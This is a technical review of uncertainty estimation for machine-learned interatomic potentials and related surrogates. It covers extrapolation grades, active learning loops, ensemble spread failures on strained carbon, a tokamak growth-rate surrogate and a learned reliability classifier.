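Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016), in *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, illustrate this with a system that has a single coordinate x between −4 and 4. Its true energy is x² + x³·exp(−x²/2), and the potential has the form θ₁x² + θ₂x³. Fitting the potential to positions the system visits at a fixed temperature gives 0.93x² + 0.21x³, with a typical error of 0.25 in units of the thermal energy. But the fitted curve has a barrier near x = −3 that is only 2.7 high, where the true energy is about 8.4, and beyond the barrier the curve falls without limit. Thermal motion eventually carries the system over the barrier.

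Fitting the potential to only the two end points, −4 and 4, gives x² + 0.0003x³. The typical error rises to 0.46, but the energy now increases at both ends, so the system stays where it should. The second potential is better for a long simulation, although the first does better on the usual accuracy test. Podryabinkin and Shapeev's extrapolation grade comes from a rule for finding such extreme points.

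### An active set with the largest determinant

Suppose that the energy of a configuration x is a weighted sum of m fixed features:

E(x) = θ₁b₁(x) + … + θₘbₘ(x)

Training finds the weights θ. Each configuration labelled by DFT gives one linear equation for them, with b₁ to bₘ as its row of coefficients. A training set usually has many more than m rows. D-optimality, a criterion from experimental design, selects the m rows that determine the weights best, meaning those that form the square matrix A with the largest absolute determinant. These rows are the active set.

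If the labels contain random noise, the weights compatible with them fill a region whose volume is proportional to 1/|det A|, so a larger |det A| means the data constrain the weights more tightly. This absolute value is also the volume of the slanted box that the rows span in feature space, so the criterion favours rows that are extreme and unlike one another.

To grade a new configuration, the program writes its row b as a combination of the active rows:

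b = c₁a₁ + … + cₘaₘ, which gives c = bA⁻¹

The extrapolation grade γ is the largest absolute value among c₁ to cₘ. By Cramer's rule, replacing row k with b multiplies |det A| by |cₖ|. A grade above 1 therefore means that swapping in the new configuration can enlarge the box by a factor of γ. The MaxVol algorithm repeats these swaps until none of them enlarges the box.

The same coefficients appear in the predicted energy of the new configuration, which is c₁E₁ + … + cₘEₘ if the potential reproduces the energies of the active set exactly. When the grade is above 1, the prediction multiplies at least one known energy, and any error in it, by more than 1.

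Take the features (1, x), which describe a straight line, and the active points x = 0 and x = 2. The active rows are (1, 0) and (1, 2), with determinant 2, and any new row is

(1, x) = (1 − x/2) · (1, 0) + (x/2) · (1, 2)

| New input | Weight on x = 0 | Weight on x = 2 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x = 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x = 5 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Replacing the point at 2 with one at 5 would raise the determinant from 2 to 5, which gives the factor of 2.5 in the last row.

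The grade depends only on the positions of the atoms, so it can be found without a DFT calculation for the new configuration. It also takes little computation, because the potential already evaluates the features to predict the energy. If the program stores A⁻¹, the grade takes about m² further operations.

### Learning on the fly in lithium

Podryabinkin and Shapeev used the grade to decide when to run a DFT calculation during molecular dynamics. After each calculation, the program updates the active set, refits the potential and continues the run with it.

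They tested a potential with 100 features on a crystal of 128 lithium atoms. At 300 K, the grade tracked the error well. For 95% of configurations, the root-mean-square (RMS) force error in eV/Å was between 0.04 and 0.22 times the grade. They then varied the threshold.

| Threshold | DFT calculations | RMS force error, eV/Å | Largest force error, eV/Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,712 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
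| 1.1 | 1,958 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 873 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 397 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 11 cut the reference calculations by a factor of nine and left the RMS error almost unchanged. The largest error more than doubled, though Podryabinkin and Shapeev call the rise slight. It also moved up and down between the lower thresholds, so part of the rise may be chance. The largest error still matters more than the RMS error, because a single bad force can destabilize a simulation.

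The stability tests were simulations of lithium near its melting point. A potential trained on a fixed data set failed about every 15 picoseconds, when atoms came unphysically close together. Adding a DFT calculation every 100 steps, whatever the configuration, raised the typical time to failure to 150 picoseconds and took 1,500 calculations. With the gate, the simulation ran for the equivalent of 0.5 microseconds without failing and needed only about 50 calculations, 5 of them in the first 150 picoseconds. At a femtosecond per step, the gate deferred to DFT on roughly one step in ten million.

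The fixed-interval method might have done better at the interval of 30 steps that its inventors used, though with more calculations. The long run also tests only whether the atoms stay in a physical arrangement. The evidence for its accuracy comes from the separate force-error tests.

Podryabinkin and Shapeev also deliberately moved a simulation outside its training range. A potential trained on crystalline lithium had a force error of 0.02 eV/Å on crystals and about 12 eV/Å on the liquid. When they raised the temperature from 450 K to 900 K with the gate on, the crystal melted after about 200 femtoseconds, and the program ran most of its new DFT calculations in the next 100 femtoseconds. A potential trained on configurations from the hot run had an error of 0.062 eV/Å on the liquid. Its error on the crystal at 300 K was 0.030 eV/Å, almost twice that of the specialised potential.

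### One threshold to collect, another to stop

Refitting in the middle of a run causes a physical problem. The new potential assigns a different energy to the same arrangement, so the total energy jumps when it should stay constant. Novikov, Gubaev and colleagues (2020), in *The MLIP package*, avoid this by keeping the potential fixed during a run and using two thresholds:

1. The program builds the active set from the current training set.
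2. It runs the simulation and saves every configuration with a grade above about 2. If the grade passes about 10, it stops the run.
3. MaxVol selects the saved configurations that enlarge the determinant, which leaves out near-duplicates.
4. DFT labels the selected configurations.
5. The program refits the potential on the larger training set and starts the simulation again.

Below the lower threshold, the error is usually not much larger than in ordinary interpolation. Between the two thresholds, the predictions are worse but still good enough to continue the run, and the configurations are useful as training data. Above the upper threshold, the atoms may be moving toward an unphysical arrangement. Novikov and colleagues report that a lower threshold between 1.1 and 5 and an upper one between 3 and 20 had worked for every material tried by then, but they advise users to run their own tests.

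Their aluminium example shows that average error can reveal little about stability. They started with 10 configurations of 108 atoms from a 90-femtosecond DFT simulation. The first potential had a force error of 13.5% on a validation set, but its first run lasted only one time step before the grade passed the upper threshold. After 58 rounds and 225 added configurations, a run of 10,000 steps finished without a flag, though the validation error had fallen only to 12%.

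Rybin, Novikov and Shapeev (2024), in *Accelerating Structure Prediction of Molecular Crystals using Actively Trained Moment Tensor Potential*, used extrapolation-grade thresholds of 2.1 and 10 to search for stable crystals of benzene and glycine. They generated 3,000 candidate crystals for each substance and used the potential to move each candidate's atoms to a nearby energy minimum. Training sets of roughly two thousand configurations were enough. The scheme is still in use, for example in *Long-range machine-learning potentials with environment-dependent charges enable predicting LO-TO splitting* (2026), which applies it to sodium chloride.

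The stopping threshold also affects how successful the loop appears. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and colleagues (2022, *Active learning strategies for atomic cluster expansion models*) trained a potential for water in 27 rounds, aiming for 50,000 steps in each. With a collecting threshold of 5 and a stopping threshold of 10, all of the first 12 runs stopped early. The team then raised the thresholds to 10 and 20 for one round, and afterwards lowered only the collecting threshold. All of the last 14 runs finished. The training set had grown to 1,277 configurations by the end, but some of the improvement may come from the higher stopping threshold.

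### Grading single atoms

Summing the features of all the atoms in a large simulation can hide one unusual atom among thousands of ordinary ones. The program can instead compute a grade for each atom, using rows that describe single neighbourhoods. This works even though DFT does not supply an energy for each atom, because the grade does not use energies. In the lithium test at a threshold of 1, selecting by neighbourhood required 1,900 DFT calculations, about half as many as selecting by summed features.

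An atom flagged in a simulation of ten thousand atoms needs a DFT label, but DFT cannot handle the whole cell. Hodapp and Shapeev cut out a region of 100–200 atoms around the flagged one and rearrange these atoms into a small cell that repeats periodically, so that those at the edges have realistic neighbours. They tested this on a screw dislocation in tungsten, a line defect whose movement lets the metal deform. The resulting potential reproduced the defect's structure and the energy barrier to its movement to within the numerical noise of DFT.

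Lysogorskiy and colleagues used the grade to design the small cell. In a simulation of 4,000 copper atoms at 1,400 K, the most unusual atom had a grade above 12. Cutting out a block around it exposed new surfaces, which gave other atoms high grades too. They therefore made the block periodic, held the atoms near the unusual one in place, and moved the outer atoms until their grades were low. They could then use DFT to label a cell that contained the unfamiliar neighbourhood and few artificial ones.

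### Gaps between the extreme points

In the straight-line example, the grade is lowest at x = 1, midway between the active points 0 and 2. It is 0.5 there whether the training set has a thousand points near x = 1 or none. If the true function is a straight line, this is correct, because two points determine the line everywhere. If the true function is x², the line through the active points gives 2 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. The gate accepts this input even though the error is larger there than anywhere else between the active points.

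More features make the grade more sensitive to gaps. For example, if the features are (1, x, x²) and the training data lie only between 0 and 0.1 and between 1.9 and 2, the largest determinant comes from three points such as 0, 0.1 and 2. The grade at x = 1 is then 5.3, well above the threshold for collecting new data, because two narrow clusters only weakly constrain the curve's three weights.

Early tests on real materials gave good results. Lysogorskiy and colleagues trained a potential on about a thousand copper structures and tested it on a far more varied set. No structure in that set had both a low grade and a large error, and the grade did as well as the disagreement within an ensemble. If anything, the grade was too cautious. When one copper atom approached another, it exceeded 1 at distances below 2.1 Å, but the forces stayed accurate down to about 1.5 Å.

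Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, found the weakness by changing the training data. They first trained potentials for tungsten on stretched crystals, snapshots from DFT simulations and simple defects, and tested them on more complex defects. The grade flagged over 99% of the test structures. The share of single atoms flagged depended on the number of features, as in the example above, and rose from about 5% with the crudest potential to about 70% with the most accurate ones.

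They then trained on two very different groups, 30 stretched crystals and 30 small spheres of tungsten surrounded by vacuum. None of the test structures were of either kind, but the grade flagged only 75% of them and 10% of their atoms. An ensemble flagged fewer than 0.1% of the structures, because the large errors on the spheres had raised its threshold. The 10% figure overstates the failure, because many atoms in a structure with a defect have almost the same neighbours as in a perfect crystal and don't need to be flagged.

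This happens because the active set includes surface atoms from the spheres, which MaxVol selects for their extreme neighbourhoods. These neighbourhoods span a box so large that it also contains many arrangements unlike anything in either group.

This can happen unintentionally during active learning. Some standard software cuts a cluster out around each flagged atom, surrounds it with vacuum and adds it to the training set. The cluster's artificial surface atoms then enter the active set and stretch the box, so the grade becomes less sensitive to new arrangements in the interior of the material, which is often the part being studied. Shuang and colleagues suggest building the active set from the central atoms only, or filling the vacuum with realistic atoms before running DFT.

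Their more general remedy is to divide the training data into groups of similar structures, compute a grade against each group separately and take the lowest. In the one-dimensional example with features (1, x), the input x = 1 has a grade of 10 against both the group between 0 and 0.1 and the group between 1.9 and 2. The lowest grade is therefore 10, so the gate rejects this input, which the combined active set accepted with a grade of about 0.5.

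In a large model of fractured tungsten, the ordinary grade flagged only a few atoms on the fracture surface. The grouped grade flagged many more, and these had larger force errors. DFT could not label a structure that large, so the errors are differences from another machine-learned potential.

### From weighted sums to networks

A neural network's energy is not a weighted sum of fixed features, so there is no obvious row b to grade. Novikov and colleagues use the derivatives of the energy with respect to the trainable parameters:

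b = (∂E/∂θ₁, …, ∂E/∂θₘ)

For a weighted sum, the derivative with respect to θⱼ is the feature bⱼ, so this definition agrees with the earlier one. For a network, the definition relies on approximating the energy as a weighted sum, which is valid for small changes in the parameters from their trained values.

*NEPMaker* (2026) applies the extrapolation grade to neuroevolution potentials, which feed a description of each atom's neighbourhood into a small network with one hidden layer. The derivative of the network's output with respect to an output weight is the value of the hidden unit that the weight multiplies. A grade computed from last-layer features, a common shortcut for networks, therefore uses only the derivatives with respect to the output weights. The hidden units use the tanh function, so these features always lie between −1 and 1. This limits how high the grade can go, however unusual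 the neighbourhood is.

A has one row and one column for each parameter, so using all the parameters soon becomes impractical. For GRACE-2L, a graph-based network potential with about 1.29 million parameters, A would have 1.7 trillion entries and take up 13 terabytes in double precision.

Computing the grade can take too much memory even for a much smaller network. In *Benchmarking Chemically Scalable Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Large-Scale Simulations of Multicomponent Alloys*, Shuang, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of potential for 16 metals, trained on more than 100,000 structures of pure metals and two-metal alloys. The software for computing the grade ran out of memory on the neuroevolution potential, so they could compute it only for the other kind, a simplified relative of GRACE-2L with about 18,000 parameters.

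On test structures that included alloys of many metals, the disagreement within an ensemble of eight potentials indicated the force errors well. The grade correlated poorly with those errors, and a threshold of 1 did not separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. As with tungsten, Shuang and colleagues attribute this to sparsely sampled regions inside a very wide box, which here spans sixteen metals, their two-metal alloys, free surfaces and severe deformation. They did not report a grouped grade for these alloys, so it is unknown whether grouping would have made the grade as good an indicator as the ensemble.

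### A latent-space grade for foundation potentials

Foundation potentials are trained on large data sets covering much of the periodic table, and users then apply them to materials outside those data sets. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) adds a grade to the GRACE family of such models. It has the same name and boundary at 1 as the earlier grade, but it measures distance from clusters of training data instead of the volume of a box.

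The first step was to choose the features. The last hidden layer of the test model has 65 values, but the network computes all of them from at most 17 numbers. The arrangement of N neighbours around an atom has 3N − 3 independent coordinates after allowing for rotation, which is 18 for seven neighbours. Different arrangements can therefore give identical last-layer features. This is a case of feature collapse, and no detector that uses only that layer can tell these arrangements apart.

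They went back to an earlier stage of the network, where 7,194 numbers describe each atom's surroundings. A fixed random projection compresses these to 128 and approximately preserves the distances between atoms. This version failed to detect extrapolation when they pulled the atoms of a crystal apart. The neighbours left the range of the potential, so all the features shrank toward zero, which lies in the middle of the training data. They therefore scale the 7,194 numbers to a fixed overall length before the projection and add three values that record the original size.

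The grade of an atom comes from three steps:

1. The program finds the nearest cluster of training atoms of the same element.
2. It measures the distance to the cluster's centre relative to how widely the cluster spreads in that direction (the Mahalanobis distance).
3. It divides this distance by a limit for the cluster, set so that only 2–5% of all training atoms have a grade above 1.

To compare detectors, they trained a model on 30,000 structures from the OMat24 data set. They then used rank correlation to measure how well each detector ranked atoms by force error, on other OMat24 structures and on an unfamiliar data set, SMAX. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means no relation.

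| Detector | OMat24 (familiar) | SMAX (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Determinant grade, last hidden layer | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Determinant grade, new features | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Determinant grade, new features, one active set per cluster | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Cluster-distance grade, last hidden layer | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Cluster-distance grade, new features | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.72 | 0.85 |

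Better features and separate clusters both improved the determinant grade, and the improvement from separate clusters supports Shuang and colleagues' explanation for tungsten. Even the best single-model grade ranked errors much less well than the ensemble. The ensemble needs three times the training and computation per step, whereas the grade adds from under 1% to about 6% to the run time. Averaging the grade over an atom's neighbours, which also affect the force on it, raised the correlations to 0.50 and 0.62.

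The grade separates accurate predictions from inaccurate ones more clearly when some atoms are far outside the training data. A full-sized GRACE model trained on OMat24 flagged 28.9% of the atoms in SMAX. Its average force error was 0.123 eV/Å on the atoms it did not flag and 8.4 eV/Å on those it did. A model trained on both data sets flagged only 3.0%. On a benchmark of candidate materials that resemble the training data, discarding the 20% of structures with a grade above 1 reduced the average energy error only from 17.7 to 16.3 meV per atom.

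### Pushing a simulation toward unfamiliar arrangements

An ordinary simulation spends most of its time in common arrangements, so it takes a long time to produce useful training data. The cluster-distance grade changes smoothly as the atoms move, at least while the nearest cluster stays the same, so the program can add a force that pushes the atoms toward higher grades. After saving a configuration, the program updates the clusters so that this configuration no longer counts as unfamiliar. The potential does not change until the collection is complete.

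Lysogorskiy and colleagues compared this with ordinary simulation for aluminium, using a larger GRACE model in place of DFT. Both methods started from the same 50 configurations and added 200. At 1,100 K, the potential trained on the pushed configurations had a force error of 8.7 meV/Å, compared with 13.7 for the one trained on ordinary simulation. On liquid aluminium, the errors were 18.4 and 37.9. Below about 700 K, ordinary simulation did slightly better because more of its data came from that range. A repeat with new starting data gave the same pattern, except for a crystal with a missing atom, where the two runs differed as much as the two methods did.

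They also used the extra force to collect training data for a foundation model, starting from 40 varied structures, and labelled the results with DFT. The model's average force error was 0.83 eV/Å on these configurations and 0.39 eV/Å on those from ordinary simulations, so the force led to arrangements that the model predicts badly. They have not yet retrained the model on the new data. Some of the configurations were also difficult for DFT, which finished for 78 of the 94 pushed configurations, compared with 69 of the 76 ordinary ones.

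## Carbon potentials: when an ensemble agrees on a wrong answer

In tests of the GRACE potentials, the disagreement among three models ranked force errors far better than any grade computed from one model. But for the tungsten potentials trained on two very different groups of structures, an ensemble flagged almost nothing. Both results follow from the fact that an ensemble's spread measures how much its models disagree.

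### The mean, the spread and the shared error

An ensemble consists of S networks that differ in some random aspect of their training. For a given input, network s predicts yₛ. The ensemble's prediction is the mean μ, and its uncertainty is the standard deviation σ, the spread:

μ = (1/S) · Σ yₛ

σ² = 1/(S − 1) · Σ (yₛ − μ)²

Neither formula includes the true value. An error shared by all the networks shifts every yₛ and the mean μ by the same amount, so it cancels in each difference yₛ − μ. Suppose five networks predict 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1, and the reference method gives 9. The mean is 8.0 and the spread is 0.07, so the error is 14 times the spread. Training more networks would only give a better estimate of the spread.

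Using the spread as an error estimate therefore assumes that, outside the training range, the networks' random differences grow at least as fast as their shared errors.

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, tested this assumption on carbon, with four ways of making the networks differ:

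- A bootstrap ensemble varies the data. Each network trains on a random draw from the training set, made with replacement and as large as the original, so it leaves out about 37% of the examples and repeats others.
- A dropout ensemble applies Monte Carlo dropout to one trained network, here with 10% of the units off.
- A random-initialization ensemble varies only the starting weights, as in the airborne survey. Many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well, and each run ends at a different one.
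- A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network during the later part of its training, here every 100 passes through the data. The random order of the training batches keeps the weights moving, so the copies differ.

The first and third methods need a full training run for every member, while the other two need one run in total.

### Committees and their two thresholds

Researchers who simulate atoms often call an ensemble a committee. Chepkasov and colleagues report that committees typically have three to eight networks. They trace an early use to Artrith and Behler, who in 2012 used the disagreement between network potentials to choose new reference calculations.

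Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *DP-GEN*, turned the idea into a program that alternates between simulation, DFT calculations and retraining. The program trains four potentials on the same data, changing only the random seed. It then runs simulations with the current potential and computes a score ε for each saved arrangement of atoms. For each atom i, it takes the four predicted forces Fᵢ and finds how far they typically lie from their mean. The score is the largest of these values:

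ε = maxᵢ √⟨ |Fᵢ − ⟨Fᵢ⟩|² ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the average over the four potentials. Zhang and colleagues use forces because the energy is a single value for the whole simulation cell, so one badly described atom may hardly change it.

Two thresholds then sort the configurations. For copper, the values were 0.05 and 0.20 eV/Å:

1. Below 0.05, the program treats the prediction as accurate and skips the DFT calculation.
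2. From 0.05 up to 0.20, the configuration is a candidate, and DFT labels a random selection of the candidates.
3. At 0.20 or above, the program discards the configuration.

Zhang and colleagues discard the configurations with the most disagreement, arguing that they are probably unphysical, for example because two atoms have come too close together. A poor early potential produces many of them, but an ordinary simulation with a better one would not reach them, so DFT calculations on them would be wasted. The upper threshold on the extrapolation grade stops a run for a similar reason. A realistic configuration that scores above 0.20 in an early round can still be useful later, if the potentials improve enough to bring its score into the middle band.

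The copper potential had to work at temperatures from very low to twice the melting point, and at pressures from 1 to 50,000 bar. The program covered the temperature range in four steps, lengthening the simulations from round to round within each step. In each round, it capped new DFT calculations at 300 per crystal structure for bulk copper and 100 for surfaces. Over 48 rounds, the simulations produced 25 million configurations, of which 7,646 (0.03%) were labelled with DFT.

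Zhang and colleagues' finished potential agreed well with DFT. It gave 0.99 eV for the energy needed to remove an atom from the crystal, against 1.02 eV from DFT. It gave 36 mJ/m² for the energy of a fault in the stacking of atomic layers, against 38 from DFT and 73 from a leading conventional formula. It was also satisfactory for three crystal structures that were not in the starting data.

Tests of material properties cannot show how many skipped configurations had a small spread but a large error. If the four potentials share an error of 1 eV/Å on some arrangement and differ by only 0.03 eV/Å, the program classifies it as accurate. The arrangement therefore gets no DFT label, and retraining does not correct the error.

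Some programs rely on the spread even more, using it to steer the simulation. Chepkasov and colleagues describe work by Kulichenko and colleagues that added an artificial force pushing the atoms toward arrangements on which an ensemble disagrees. For proton transfer within an acetylacetone molecule at 350 K, the added force produced 90 transfers in half a nanosecond, while ordinary simulation produced none. Such a force can lead the simulation to unfamiliar arrangements only if the spread keeps rising toward them.

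### Carbon inside the training range

Kurniawan and colleagues used 4,788 configurations of diamond, graphite, and one- and two-layer graphene, with energies and forces from DFT. Graphene is a single sheet of carbon atoms, and graphite is a stack of such sheets. Most configurations came from DFT simulations at 300–900 K, with some at 1,500 K. The set also included single graphene sheets stretched or compressed by up to 3%.

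Their potential describes each atom's surroundings by a fixed list of numbers and feeds it to a network with three hidden layers of 128 tanh units. Each ensemble had 100 members, many more than a typical committee, so that a small sample would not distort the spread. A random tenth of the configurations served as the test set.

| Ensemble | Training runs | Energy error on test set, meV/atom | Force error on test set, meV/Å |
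|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 100 | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| Dropout | 1 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Random initialization | 100 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Snapshots | 1 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

In these tests the average spread was about as large as the average error, measured as a root mean square. Dropout gave the most conservative error bars, with an average spread that matched or exceeded the average error. The bootstrap's spread had the strongest correlation with the error but was often too small, especially for forces. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that it was too small because successive frames of a simulation are nearly alike. When a random draw leaves one frame out, it usually keeps a close neighbour, so the networks end up with similar training sets. Random initialization and snapshots performed almost identically, although snapshots take a hundredth of the training runs.

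Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that the spread is a reliable stand-in for the error within the range of the data. Their results support this better for averages than for single predictions, because the correlation between spread and error was generally weak for every method except the bootstrap. The test was also easy, because the test frames came from the same simulations as the training frames, and for most ensembles Kurniawan and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest error on the test set.

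### Carbon under stretch and compression

For the harder test, they computed the energies of perfect diamond, graphene and graphite crystals at absolute zero while changing the lattice constant by up to 10% in either direction. The lattice constant is the distance over which a crystal repeats. They took the DFT energies as correct. They also computed the frequencies at which each crystal vibrates.

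For graphene and graphite near their natural size, the predictions were accurate and the DFT energies lay within one standard deviation of them. Under strong stretching or compression, the predictions drifted away from DFT, and the spread often grew too slowly to cover the gap. For diamond, most of the DFT energies lay outside that range. The true energy rises when diamond is stretched, but all four ensembles predicted a curve that went flat, with a narrow spread around it. For diamond's vibration frequencies, the bands were wide but still missed the DFT values.

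To check whether the crystals lay outside the training range, Kurniawan and colleagues projected the description of each atom's surroundings onto the two directions that capture 98% of the variation in the training data. In this projection, strongly compressed graphene and graphite fell outside the main cluster of training points. The diamond test crystals barely overlapped with the training data, even though 759 of the training configurations were diamond.

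Kurniawan and colleagues then plotted the spread against the lattice constant and marked the training range. Just beyond that range, the spread rose modestly, as it should, but more slowly than the error. Further out, it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble and all three crystals, though for graphene and graphite it happened only when they changed the lattice constant by up to 20%.

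They repeated the test with SchNet, a graph network that learns its own description of each atom's surroundings. They trained it on the same data until its errors within the training range were comparable. Its error bars were also too narrow outside that range, and in some cases the spread levelled off.

A small spread can therefore mean either that the input is familiar or that it is very far from the data. If structures with a spread below a lower threshold are accepted as accurate, both kinds are accepted. A running simulation has some protection because atoms move in small steps, so they usually pass through the zone just outside the data, where the spread is higher, before they reach the zone where it falls. This protection fails if the modest rise in spread stays below the threshold. Scoring a ready-made pool of structures offers no such protection, because the pool may include structures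 from the far zone and none from the zone between. An artificial force that pushes atoms toward higher spread would carry them to the peak of the spread and hold them there.

### Why the spread might stop growing

Kurniawan and colleagues first considered whether the tanh units saturate. Far from the data, a unit's input may be so large that its output stays at −1 or 1 and no longer responds to the atoms' positions. They tested this by examining the last hidden layer's outputs in the bootstrap ensemble for graphene at three lattice constants. At 2.0 Å, far outside the data, the outputs clustered at the two extremes and the ensemble's spread was low. At 2.3 Å, where the spread was high, the outputs were more scattered. But the outputs also clustered at the extremes near the natural lattice constant, well inside the training range.

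Saturated outputs are thus not a sign of extrapolation by themselves, and Kurniawan and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. Saturation would also explain only part of the pattern. If every unit is saturated, each network returns a fixed energy per atom, and separately trained networks can return different energies. The spread would then level off, but it would fall only if those energies were close together. SchNet's usual activation functions do not level off for large inputs, so something else must contribute there. Testing other activation functions in the carbon network would help settle the question, but Kurniawan and colleagues left that for later work.

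Saturation would be more harmful for a committee that compares forces. The force is the negative slope of the energy, and the slope of a tanh unit is 1 − tanh², which falls from 1 at zero input to about 0.01 at an input of 3. Saturated networks would therefore all predict forces close to zero and agree, even if their energies differed.

Another suggestion, which Kurniawan and colleagues did not test, is that the networks lack the information to differ meaningfully so far from the data, so their predictions collapse toward one another. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), by Kang and colleagues, offers a possible mechanism, in which networks drift toward the best constant guess. That guess depends on the training data and hardly at all on the random seed, so every member of an ensemble would drift toward nearly the same value. The flat energy curve for stretched diamond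 would fit this explanation, but checking it would require comparing the flat value with the average energy in the training data. The explanation also does not account for why the spread rises first.

Kurniawan and colleagues also tested whether the ensembles had too little variety by raising the share of units switched off for diamond from 10% to as much as 80%. The uncertainty bands widened, and the predicted energy began to rise under stretching, as it should. They regard the better energies as a coincidence, since neither the error nor the spread changed much under compression. The spread still fell under extreme compression and, for some dropout settings, under extreme stretching. At 80%, the network could no longer learn the shape of the curve and predicted almost the same energy everywhere, with little variation between members. Extra dropout can therefore make the error bars wider,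 but it did not make the spread follow the error.

Ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty and leave out aleatoric uncertainty, but Kurniawan and colleagues say that noise in the data usually plays a minor part in extrapolation errors. They think it more likely that ensembles underestimate epistemic uncertainty far from the data. They suggest adding a measure of distance from the training set, as the cluster-distance grade for GRACE does.

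Rescaling the error bars against known errors does not remove the ambiguity either. Chepkasov and colleagues describe AiiDA-TrainsPot, a workflow that adjusts a committee's disagreement to match its errors against new DFT calculations as it collects data, and they include carbon among the test materials. This corrects the size of the disagreement, but if the adjustment is a constant factor, the disagreement still rises and falls in the same places.

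### A fusion surrogate whose spread followed its error

Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, found a more useful spread. Their surrogate is for tokamaks whose plasma has a tall, stretched cross-section. Such a plasma tends to drift up or down until it hits the wall. The drift grows as exp(γt), where γ is the growth rate the surrogate predicts. At γ = 100 per second, the drift grows by a factor of 2.7 every 10 milliseconds. Control systems need γ quickly, but the reference method, the MEQ-FGE-L code, takes about three minutes per plasma state, while the surrogate takes 35 milliseconds on one processor core.

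The training and test data combined 10,162 measured plasma states from Alcator C-Mod, a tokamak at MIT, with 8,734 synthetic scenarios for SPARC, a newer machine that has not yet run experiments. MEQ-FGE-L labelled all of them. The split kept all states from one experiment or scenario together, which is a stricter test than the random split of carbon frames because no test state had a neighbour from the same run in the training set. The mean absolute error was 5.4 per second on C-Mod and 12.7 on SPARC.

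Kumar and colleagues trained five networks with different random seeds and sorted the test states into four equal groups by spread. The average error rose steadily across the groups, from 3.1 per second in the group with the smallest spread to 18.3 in the group with the largest. The spread also rose with a state's distance from the centre of the training data (rank correlation 0.73).

The error bars still became less reliable toward the edge. The 90% intervals contained 89.2% of the true values on C-Mod and 86.8% on SPARC. For SPARC states with an especially tall plasma or especially high pressure, the intervals widened, but too little, and contained only 81.4% of the true values.

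To test a real change of machine, Kumar and colleagues trained the surrogate on C-Mod alone, tested it on SPARC states, and compared it with a version trained on both machines. A state is flagged if its spread is more than twice the average on the validation data.

| SPARC test states | Trained on C-Mod only | Trained on both machines |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, per second | 18.7 | 8.1 |
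| Mean spread, per second | 24.3 | 7.6 |
| Share of states flagged | 67% | 12% |

Without SPARC data, the error more than doubled and the spread more than tripled, so the ensemble was too cautious on average. A third of the states were still not flagged, and the averages do not show whether the predictions for those states were accurate.

These results contradict the carbon study less directly than they may appear to, because both tests stay near the edge of the training data, where the carbon ensembles' spread also rose. For the test on a new machine, Kumar and colleagues chose SPARC states whose main parameters, such as plasma height, overlapped those of C-Mod, so the shift was mostly in the walls and coils. In the test on tall plasmas, the training data included a few examples of similar height. The crystals for which the spread fell lay much further from the training data, and Kumar and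 colleagues have no comparable test.

Their surrogate also made some confident mistakes. As an alarm for growth rates above 100 per second, it missed 2.2% of the fast-growing states on C-Mod and 5.8% on SPARC. Most missed states had a raised spread, but 11% of the misses on SPARC had a spread below 1.8 times the validation average. About 6 in every 1,000 fast-growing SPARC states would therefore trigger neither the growth-rate alarm nor a warning from the spread. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues say the surrogate cannot be the only safety barrier.

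There is also no fast and accurate method to fall back on when a state is flagged. The reference method is far too slow for a control cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds. A simpler code that treats the plasma as a rigid body runs in about a millisecond, but in a direct comparison its mean error was 31.7 per second, against 5.4 for the surrogate, and it underestimated growth in the most unstable plasmas. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose using the surrogate directly when the spread is below 1.5 times the validation average, watching more closely up to 2.5 times, and beyond that taking cautious control action or relying on an independent monitor. The five networks would take about 175 milliseconds to run one after another on a single core, so they have to run in parallel.

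### One potential and a small classifier

Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, propose replacing the ensemble with a classifier that reads the internal features of a single potential. They argue that predicting the size of an error is harder than it needs to be, since the user mostly wants to know whether to accept a prediction or run DFT. Their method, PROBE, works in four steps:

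1. The program computes the potential's energy error on each molecule in its training set and finds the median error.
2. Molecules with an error below the median get the label "reliable", and the others get "unreliable".
3. A classifier with 567,000 parameters learns to predict the label from the potential's features for each atom, the predicted energy and the number of atoms. The potential itself stays frozen.
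4. For a new molecule, the classifier returns a probability that the prediction is reliable.

The classifier combines the atoms' features through an attention layer, which lets each atom's representation depend on all the others and gives each atom a weight. In the examples that Mehdi and colleagues show, the weights were highest on iodine, bromine and other unusual parts of molecules with unreliable predictions. PROBE adds less than 1% to the time for one prediction, whereas an ensemble of four models quadruples it.

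PROBE was tested on AIMNet2, a potential for organic molecules trained on 20 million DFT calculations. A prediction counted as reliable if its error was below the median of 1.64 kcal/mol. This was true for 60% of the 3.76 million test molecules, so always answering "reliable" would be right 60% of the time. PROBE was right for 71.6% of the molecules. An ensemble of four AIMNet2 models was right for 57.6% when the half of the molecules with the largest spread was counted as unreliable.

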